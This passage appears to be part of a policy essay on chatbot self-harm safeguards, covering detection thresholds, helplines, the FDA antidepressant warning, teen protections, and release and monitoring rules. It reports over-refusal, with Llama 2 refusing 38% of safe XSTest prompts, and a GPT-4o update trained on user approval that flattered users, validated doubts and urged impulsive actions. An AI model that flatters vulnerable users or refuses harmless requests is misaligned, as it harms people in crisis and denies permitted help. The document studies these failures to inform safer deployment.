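If 1 in 25,000 at-risk conversations contains a severe output and 1 in 100 of those leads to a death, each at-risk conversation has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of leading to a death. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, removing that chance is worth $5.68 per conversation. The next table uses invented costs for false alarms and is based on the generous assumption that every response removes the chance completely.

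| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Respond if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| More careful tone | 1 cent | 0.18% |
| Helpline message | 10 cents | 1.7% |
| More cautious model | 50 cents | 8.1% |
| Ended chat | $5 | 47% |

A more careful tone is justified once the probability that a conversation is at-risk is just above 0.15%, the share of at-risk conversations in all traffic, so the deployer could almost use that tone in every conversation. Even on these favourable assumptions, ending the chat is justified only when that probability is close to 50%.

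Each threshold applies to the chance that a particular conversation is at-risk, not to the average across all flagged conversations. Although 12% of the first detector's flags are correct, the conversations that barely qualified may have only a 1% chance of being at-risk. For those, the deployer should do no more than change the tone, even if the 12% average would seem to justify passing every flagged conversation to a cautious model.

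Contacting a relative is hard to justify by the risk of severe outputs alone, because a false alarm might frighten the family and lose the user's trust. If a false alarm does $50 of harm, the threshold is 90%. The better justification is that the person may be in danger whatever the chatbot does. A yearly suicide risk of 1 in 100 is about 1 in 5,200 a week. If a relative's call lowered that week's risk by 1%, it would be worth about $27 and the threshold would be 65%. If it lowered the risk by 10%, the threshold would be about 15%. Whether a deployer should send such alerts therefore depends heavily on how much they reduce the risk.

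Human reviewers can rule out many false alarms before anything intrusive happens. At two minutes per conversation, reviewing everything the first detector flags would take about 945 full-time staff. Reviewing what the strictest detector flags would take 71, but reviewers would never see half of the at-risk conversations. A deployer can use a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for sending a conversation to a reviewer.

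### Reactions to refusals and helpline messages

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, a fault known as *over-refusal*. XSTest, a test that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as one asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. That model is old, but any detector that relies on vocabulary will make similar mistakes with people who write that a deadline is killing them.

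A refusal or a scripted message can be counterproductive for people who really are distressed. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden other people, so a message telling them to call a friend suggests what they were trying to avoid.

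The more serious a participant's condition was, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis, so intrusive responses are least welcome to the people they are meant for. Escalation may still be right, since someone in a crisis may reject help that would save them, and a survey of people who already use chatbots for support will attract those who like using them that way. But unwelcome responses can weaken detection by teaching users to hide their thoughts. If a fifth of the example product's at-risk users did so, a detector that caught 90% of the others would catch 108,000 conversations a week instead of 135,000 and miss 42,000 instead of 15,000.

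Helplines reduce immediate risk for the people who call them. However, few people call after seeing a number out of context, according to research reviewed in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own study combined interviews of 16 experts with written accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. It concludes that a good response reduces any intention to do harm and makes the user more ready to take a helpful step, such as contacting another person. A chatbot might do that by asking who the user trusts and helping to draft a message to that person. Many safety tests check for a phone number instead, perhaps partly because this kind of reply is harder to test for.

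A deployer should also find out how the chatbot responds when a user declines a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes a way to test this. A simulated user discloses suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity and declines each referral, up to ten times, then asks to change the subject and sends ten lines about medieval history. The refusals show whether the chatbot stops offering referrals too early or repeats them mechanically, and the history lines can show whether it keeps treating the user as a patient after the subject has changed.

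### Evidence that chatbots help people in distress

Ending a chat or refusing to talk about suicide also prevents replies that might have helped. The best-known evidence that chatbots can help comes from users of Replika, a companion app. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The paper's summary describes the same 3% as reporting that Replika halted their suicidal thoughts, which is a weaker claim.

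These accounts deserve some weight because no question prompted them. But people can't observe what they would have done without the app, and the survey had no comparison group. The sample also left out anyone who had quit within a month, and it could not include anyone who had died. If the 3% figure were literally true and applied to the example product, the chatbot would have stopped 1.5 million people from attempting suicide. A population of 50 million would normally have about 90,000 attempts a year, if attempts are 20 times as common as deaths. Either these students were very unlike ordinary users, or many were describing relief from suicidal thoughts rather than a prevented attempt.

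Replika was also a different kind of product when Maples and colleagues collected their data in late 2021. It mixed generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users to a crisis line if they used certain keywords about depression, suicide or abuse. Some of the benefit may have come from those safeguards.

With a randomised trial, researchers don't have to guess what would have happened otherwise. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among those who used it for four weeks than among those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because any regular attention might have helped. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that such trials tend to exclude people at high risk and to test specialised products, so they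 reveal little about suicidal people using general chatbots. In their own survey, the benefits were broadly shared among participants, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported relying more on AI and receiving more replies that facilitated harm.

Ending a chat deprives the user of ordinary good replies, which matters even if their benefit is small. If the example product ended every at-risk conversation that the first detector caught, it would end about 7 million a year. On the assumptions behind the table of responses, this would prevent about 2.8 deaths from severe outputs. But if ordinary good replies save one life per million at-risk conversations, it would also lead to about seven deaths that those replies would have prevented. A milder response that keeps the conversation going would avoid most of those deaths.

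### The antidepressant warning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar choice in 2004, when it found that antidepressants could make some young patients suicidal. It had pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. According to the FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. The agency ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and told doctors to watch young patients closely.

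No one in those trials died by suicide, but this is weak evidence about the risk of suicide. If half the patients took a drug, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 suicide per 730 patients taking one. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, add that most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients and gave the others regular clinical attention.

The FDA then asked manufacturers for the data from their adult trials. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) describes the pooled analysis, which covered 372 trials with 99,231 participants. The effect of the drugs varied by age, which a single average would have hidden. Among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on an antidepressant as on a placebo. The drugs had no net effect between 25 and 64, and protected people aged 65 and over.

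There is good evidence that treatment fell after the FDA's warning. Lu and colleagues (2014) followed 7.5 million patients, and PsychiatryOnline reported that antidepressant use in the second year was 31% lower among adolescents and 24.3% lower among young adults. It also fell by 14.5% among older adults, whom the warning didn't cover. There is much less evidence of the closer monitoring that the FDA wanted. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the eleven studies with the strongest designs. Only one had measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence that monitoring had increased.

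Researchers still disagree about whether the fall in treatment led to deaths. Lu and colleagues found 21.7% more poisonings with psychiatric drugs among adolescents, which they treated as suicide attempts, but no change in suicide deaths. In 2020 they reported that youth suicides had risen after the warnings, reversing an earlier decline (Psychiatric News, *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings*). Soumerai and colleagues also concluded that poisonings and suicides had increased markedly, and called for the FDA to reconsider the warnings. A 2026 article by Khan and colleagues, published by the Cato Institute, attributes 2,365 excess deaths of children and 3,593 of young adults to the warnings.

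Spielmans and colleagues reply that poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that the share of young people taking antidepressants changed by less than one percentage point in the 2014 study. If fewer than 1 in 100 adolescents lost their medication, and this alone raised attempts by 21.7%, those adolescents must have made additional attempts at more than 20 times the average adolescent's rate. Depressed teenagers do attempt suicide far more often than others, but that would be a very large effect for a drug. Falls in diagnosis and therapy could account for some of the rise.

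Timing also counts against the larger claims. Stone and colleagues report that between early 2005 and the end of 2007, while prescribing to young people fell by 20%, suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30% among those aged 15 to 19. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because 2004 was an unusually bad year. In their own figures, the rate for the younger girls was 57% of its 2004 level in 2003 and 54% in 2007, so it hardly changed between those two years. Still, suicides didn't rise while prescribing fell, and the large increase among girls came after 2012, when prescribing had recovered. Mosholder and Hammad contributed research to the FDA's original decision and so have a stake in it, but anyone can check the national death figures they use.

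The FDA's warning probably reduced treatment, may not have increased monitoring, and had an uncertain effect on deaths. A chatbot deployer that adds a safeguard could likewise drive away people it was helping without getting the behaviour it wanted from those who stay. The deployer has one advantage over the FDA, because it can count how many users open a helpline link, abandon the conversation or never mention suicide again.

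### Safeguards now in use

Four measures illustrate how differently companies have chosen whom to protect and how strongly to intervene.

| Measure | Who is covered | Cost of a false alarm | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Users it judges to be under 18 | An adult loses some content until an age check | About 12% of minors classed as adults |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | All users identified as under 18 | A user who was not at risk loses the main feature | No known measure of its effect on self-harm |
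| ChatGPT's parental alerts | Teenagers with linked accounts | A frightened parent and a less trusting teenager | No alerts on more than a dozen new test accounts |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Adults who enrol | An unnecessary call from a friend | None published at launch |

Age prediction has a much higher base rate than suicide detection, which makes false alarms less of a problem. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week and that the system took about 12% of them, or 12 million, for adults. If it also mistook 1% of some 800 million adults for minors, a rate assumed here for illustration, about 92% of the users it placed in the teenage version would still be under 18.

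OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals its system uses, including the age of the account, the hours when someone is active and the age they give. When the prediction is uncertain, the system defaults to the safer version. Adults can reverse a mistake with a selfie, but some don't want to. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many of these adults minded the extra click less than having to hand over more personal details to correct the error.

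Outside testers found far more misses than expected from the 12% figure. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers using accounts registered to adults sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested they were teenagers, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. New accounts run by adult testers may lack the months of school-day habits that the system relies on. But a stated age of 13 is strong evidence, and ignoring it is hard to defend when wrongly moving an adult to the teen version has such mild effects.

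Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025, limited them to two hours a day at first, and completed the ban that November. The ban doesn't depend on judging anyone's state of mind, so a teenager can't evade it by hiding distress. It is also the least targeted of the four safeguards. If minors are at risk as often as the example product's other users, it removes open-ended chat from 666 who are not at risk for each one who is. It does nothing for adults, who account for most of the Human Line Project's reports. A fall in harmful chats on Character.AI wouldn't prove that teenagers were safer, because some will have moved to other apps or claimed to be older.

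Parental alerts are the most intrusive measure for minors, and tests suggest they are rarely sent. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent got an alert. The few alerts that did arrive came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A system with a high threshold would behave roughly this way, since repeated warning signs make a real crisis more likely. But it would not alert the parents of a teenager who discloses a suicide plan on the first day.

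In another part of the tests, 450 prompts produced two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. A message can warrant a helpline number without warranting an alert to a parent, so the detection rate is not 2 in 251. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take several hours, and that it aims to send alerts within an hour after that. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

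ChatGPT's replies also changed when the teenage version arrived. Fowler reports that among prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%. ChatGPT more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. Few people call a number they see out of context, so this change could be an improvement for some teenagers, though not for those in danger from adults at home.

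Trusted Contact gives adults more control. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the classifier detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then decides whether to send the contact a short message that gives the general reason but no chat content. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. It concedes that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through.

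Consent, a warning and human review all make a false alarm less harmful, so this design can justify a lower threshold than alerts the user never agreed to. Its weakness is that people who have nobody to nominate, or who fear being a burden, are unlikely to enrol. Comparing those who enrol with those who don't would therefore be weak evidence of whether the alerts work. A randomised trial would have to compare everyone invited to enrol with everyone not invited, and the groups would need to be very large if few accepted.

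## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing a model

Detectors and alerts protect users of a particular model, but chatbot companies replace their models every few weeks or months, and each replacement can change how often severe outputs occur. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented release that went wrong, because the company published an account of it and journalists interviewed employees.

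### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains an update by having the model write answers, scoring them on a mix of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

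According to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, the company's engineers made many candidates for the final version and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The winner was a version that employees called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

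The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it prolonged conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but says their concern was mainly about tone and style and that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

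None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. A model can pass such tests and still agree with a deluded user who never asks a dangerous question.

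OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users complained almost immediately about absurd flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

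GG, the version before HH, was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG partly to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

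Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an early trial with volunteers, and publish the known limitations of each update.

### How small approvals outvoted a warning

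An approval rate gives every conversation one vote. Suppose users of the example product approve of 60% of conversations with the old model. A more flattering model raises this to 63% in ordinary conversations but gets no approval at all in at-risk ones. Overall approval is then

$$0.9985 \times 63\% + 0.0015 \times 0\% \approx 62.9\%$$

The new model wins easily, even assuming that every at-risk user disliked it. Many of them would actually have approved, since people often give high ratings to conversations in which they appear to have adopted false beliefs.

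Whether users return daily is also a poor measure of safety. Khaleej Times describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because struggling people use chatbots more, but a company still can't assume that a rise in use means its users are better off.

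The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both the training and the test.

The testers, by contrast, did not quantify their unease. One way to weigh it is to compare the cost of delaying an update with the cost of releasing a faulty one. If an update to the example product is worth 1 cent a week to each user, a week's delay costs $500,000. The faulty update imagined earlier, which caused 15 deaths a week, would cost $213 million in that week. Delaying for a week is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault exceeds about 1 in 430, provided that further testing would find it. Experienced testers' judgment that a model feels wrong could easily justify an estimate that high.

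Commercial pressure discourages companies from waiting. In October 2025, after OpenAI released a safer model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A company with that goal has a reason to trust an A/B test that measures whether users come back each day.

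### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and customisation that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

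*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, gives another reason for the withdrawal. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. If so, the company withdrew the model partly on safety grounds without telling the public how much harm it had found or how much it would have accepted. Lawyers for the plaintiffs attribute the withdrawal to their lawsuits.

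More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them to keep the model. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025, the month of the faulty update. Like the Replika users' accounts, his can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but one model may harm some at-risk users and help others. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that losing the model could lead some users to suicide. A deployer could test that fear by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing how many at-risk conversations each group has.

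Withdrawing a model from an app doesn't always end its use. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still reach GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own replacements. These may lack ChatGPT's detectors and helpline messages, and the most attached users are the most likely to build them.

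### Published release criteria

A company can set a pass mark for self-harm tests, require that a new model be no worse than the old one, or merely publish a score. OpenAI publishes the most detailed scores. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, and later system cards compare each new model with earlier ones. OpenAI released two everyday models in 2026 after some of these scores had fallen.

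| Share of replies within policy | GPT-5.2 Instant, then GPT-5.3 Instant (March) | GPT-5.5 Instant, then GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, final reply only | 92.3%, then 89.5% | 93.7%, then 93.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 92.0%, then 91.1% | 96.7%, then 90.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 95.2%, then 99.2% | 98.9%, then 96.1% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a model with fewer needless caveats and dead ends. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* notes that it also refused fewer harmless questions. OpenAI therefore accepted lower self-harm scores in a release that reduced minor failures. It may have been right, but outsiders can't check because it published no ratio for weighing self-harm failures against minor ones.

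In March, as in August, OpenAI pointed to live trials that had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. According to the OpenAI card for GPT-5.1, live and offline results differ partly because live measurements show how users react to a new model, while the offline tests resemble a worst case, often long conversations that already contain an older model's bad replies. These live trials are better evidence than the approval ratings of April 2025 because they measured bad replies directly. But they can still miss a change in the rarest failures, and in both years OpenAI gave more weight to live results from mostly ordinary users than to a warning from a more demanding test.

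In August, OpenAI referred to a "safety bar" without giving a number. Even a published pass mark would mean little unless the test stayed the same. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on simulated self-harm conversations in its own card in March and 81.6% in the August card, so it would have passed a 90% mark in March and failed it in August. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because its tests, graders and policies change.

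A rule that a new model must be no worse than the old one also needs careful wording. OpenAI calls two models comparable when it finds no statistically significant difference, but a small test can miss a real one. Suppose the old model fails 50 of 1,000 test conversations and the new one fails 65 of another 1,000. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, yet the results are compatible with an increase of as much as 3.5 percentage points. Drug researchers use a *non-inferiority test*, which a new treatment passes only if the data rule out that it is worse by more than a margin chosen beforehand. With a margin of one percentage point, the new model would fail unless a larger test ruled out a bigger increase than that.

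OpenAI has firmer rules for other dangers than for self-harm. Its card for GPT-6 Astra describes a level of cyberattack ability that triggers stricter safeguards, and it describes alignment tests that can block even internal use. For self-harm, the card reports only that the model did at least as well as its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added results on MentalHealthBench, an open test that more than 80 licensed experts helped build, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

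Other companies appear to have no numerical pass mark for self-harm either. Anthropic publishes test results, and it released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 despite the worse responses described earlier. Google compared general content-safety results with the previous model's in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025). It also stated that the model had met launch thresholds for child safety, but did not publish the thresholds. The best-known protection at Character.AI, a companion-app company, is its ban on open-ended chat for minors, which restricts who can use a model but sets no standard for the model itself.

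An outside test could provide a common standard. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from at least eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Differences that large could support a pass mark. Transluce also found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or assisted suicide, but it ran only about 650 conversations per version on average. Even if 650 independent conversations produced no severe outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 220, which is far too high a ceiling for such outputs.

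### Monitoring after release

Companies learn of some problems that release tests miss through complaints. In March 2025, a month before HH, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were early incident reports, but nobody could tell from them how common such conversations were.

Suppose people report 1 in 20 of the example product's ten weekly severe outputs. The deployer gets three reports every six weeks on average. It then installs a fix and receives none for six weeks. If the fix did nothing and reports arrive independently, the chance of that silence is

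$$e^{-10 \times 0.05 \times 6} = e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

If the fix only halved severe outputs, there would still be a 22% chance of six weeks without a report, so the company can't tell from the lack of reports whether the fix halved the problem or eliminated it. Some people may also stop reporting once the company announces that it has solved the problem. If users report only 1 in 100 severe outputs, there is a 55% chance of six weeks without a report even if the fix changed nothing.

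Public incident databases depend on what journalists cover. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, treats eight lawsuits and the model's retirement as one incident. Such entries can alert a deployer to a new kind of failure, but counting them doesn't measure how often that failure occurs.

Reading random conversations is thorough but far too slow, since a team that read 10,000 a week would find a severe output about once in 1,000 weeks. A detector that catches 90% of at-risk conversations and clears 99.9% of others would narrow the search to about 235,000 conversations a week. A grading model that catches 90% of severe outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations could then leave about 240 for people to read. If severe outputs are a thousand times as common in at-risk conversations,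 six occur there each week and the readers would find 4.9 of them, almost ten times as many as users report. This estimate assumes that the detector and the grader miss different cases, but both might miss a gentle reply to a veiled hint.

A steady count makes a statistical alarm possible. With an average of 4.9 confirmed severe outputs a week, chance alone produces a week with 12 or more about once every four years. If the deployer sets its alarm at 12 and the true rate doubles, the alarm will go off after about three and a half weeks on average. An alarm set at four user reports in a week would take about a year to go off after the same change.

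Smaller increases can stay below a weekly limit for a long time. A *CUSUM chart* adds up the excess instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the week's count, and $k$ is a reference level between the normal rate and the rate the deployer wants to detect. With $k$ at 7, three weeks with counts of 9, 10 and 8 raise the total from 0 to 2, then 5, then 6, although none of these counts would trigger the weekly alarm. The deployer can simulate normal weeks to find a limit for the total that rarely gives a false alarm.

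Releasing an update to a few users first mainly helps catch large or obvious faults. If 1% of the example product's users received the update that causes 1,500 severe outputs a week at full scale, reviewers would find about 12 in the first week instead of the usual 0.05. They wouldn't notice an update that only doubled the usual rate. OpenAI caught HH within days because its flattery was obvious to ordinary users, but GG's effect on a small number of vulnerable people was much harder to see.

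### A combined procedure

A deployer could combine these methods with harm weights and a risk ceiling in five steps:

1. Before testing, sort failures into classes: those that could contribute to a death, those that cause lasting harm such as dependence, and minor ones.
2. Set a ceiling on the gravest class, as a rate per at-risk conversation.
3. Among versions below the ceiling, choose the one with the least weighted harm, using a published ratio.
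4. Report the results for at-risk users separately, and look for a way to protect them if they lose while others gain.
5. Before release, fix the triggers for restricting or withdrawing the model, and put the fallback version through the same tests.

Suppose the example product's ceiling is a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for someone who is in crisis all year, and the deployer must assume that 1 in 100 severe outputs is fatal. That allows 750 severe outputs a year in at-risk conversations, or about 14 a week. The current rate of six a week is below that limit.

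Observing no severe outputs in 31,200 at-risk conversations would show, by the rule of three, that a new model meets this ceiling. But a model as safe as the current one would fail that test 71% of the time. A better test replays 250,000 at-risk conversations and accepts up to 15 severe outputs. A model exactly at the ceiling would pass about 3% of the time, and a model as safe as the current one would pass 95% of the time. These rates assume that graders catch every severe output. If graders miss a tenth of them, the deployer should accept at most 13.

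If both of the severe outputs added by the update considered earlier occur in at-risk conversations, the number of severe outputs in those conversations rises from six to eight a week, which is below the ceiling. But at 10 cents per minor failure, the update saves $100,000 a week, which is less than the value assigned to the deaths it would cause, so it fails the third step.

Based on the fourth step, the deployer could keep using the old model in the 235,000 conversations that its detector flags and use the new one everywhere else. If the detector catches 90% of at-risk conversations in time, the update adds only 0.2 severe outputs a week, at a cost of $28,400, and keeps more than 99% of the savings. The deployer should then release the update with this restriction. However, the detector might recognise a crisis only after the new model has replied several times, which would reduce the benefit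 of the restriction.

For the fifth step, the deployer could adopt the following triggers. All counts are of severe outputs in at-risk conversations that reviewers have confirmed.

| Count | What it suggests | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in a week | Probably more than chance | Stop the rollout and return at-risk conversations to the old model |
| 47 in four weeks | A true rate around the ceiling | Withdraw the new model |
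| 20 in a day | A gross fault | Withdraw it immediately, without a meeting |

Rolling back quickly matters most for gross faults. OpenAI completed its rollback of HH about five days after it began releasing the update. An update that caused 15 deaths a week would cause about 11 in that time, or about four if the rollback were completed after two days.

The procedure would not automatically have stopped HH, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025 and a ceiling applies only to failures that someone has listed. A rule delaying release for a week whenever expert testers raised a specific objection would have been more useful. In August 2026 the procedure would have done more, because OpenAI would have had to replay a large set of real at-risk conversations before release instead of investigating the disagreement afterwards. The fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score doesn't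 show that the model exceeded any ceiling, because the test conversations were deliberately hard.

### Verification and under-reporting

Critics can object that nobody can verify such a ceiling. The test covers only conversations that the deployer recognises as at-risk. To check that a detector catches 90% of at-risk conversations, reviewers would have to read about 6,700 unflagged conversations for each missed case they found. The assumed fatality rate is also a guess.

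This objection defeats a claim that the product causes no more than a stated number of deaths. It is weaker against using the ceiling as a rule for tests, because an authority can set the assumptions and the number of failures allowed, then check whether a deployer followed the rule. A model that fails the test is almost certainly worse than the authority intended, but passing doesn't rule out dangers the test doesn't cover.

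Under-reporting is harder to deal with, because a deployer that may have to withdraw its product has a reason to find fewer severe outputs. It could define them narrowly, delete conversations sooner, or make its detector less sensitive. If the detector caught 50% of at-risk conversations instead of 90%, the weekly count would fall from 4.9 to 2.7, an apparent improvement of 44% with no change in safety.

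Outside auditors can look for this in two ways. They can plant simulated conversations that contain severe outputs and see how many the deployer finds. They can also compare its records with complaints that reached someone else, such as a regulator or a support group. Suppose that in a year outsiders collect 26 severe outputs from the example product, the deployer's reviewers find 253, and 13 appear on both lists. The deployer has found half of the outsiders' cases, so the total is probably about twice its own count:

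$$\frac{26 \times 253}{13} = 506$$

The true number is 520. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many animals live in an area. It works only if the two lists are independent. Blatant cases are more likely both to provoke a complaint and to trigger a detector, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Auditors need access to private conversations for most of this work, and companies have begun to allow some. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, and Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with them. A regulator could require such access, and could penalise a deployer for missing planted cases but not for honestly reporting a high count. This would reduce the incentive to under-report but not remove it, because the deployer would still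 have to restrict a model that exceeded the ceiling.
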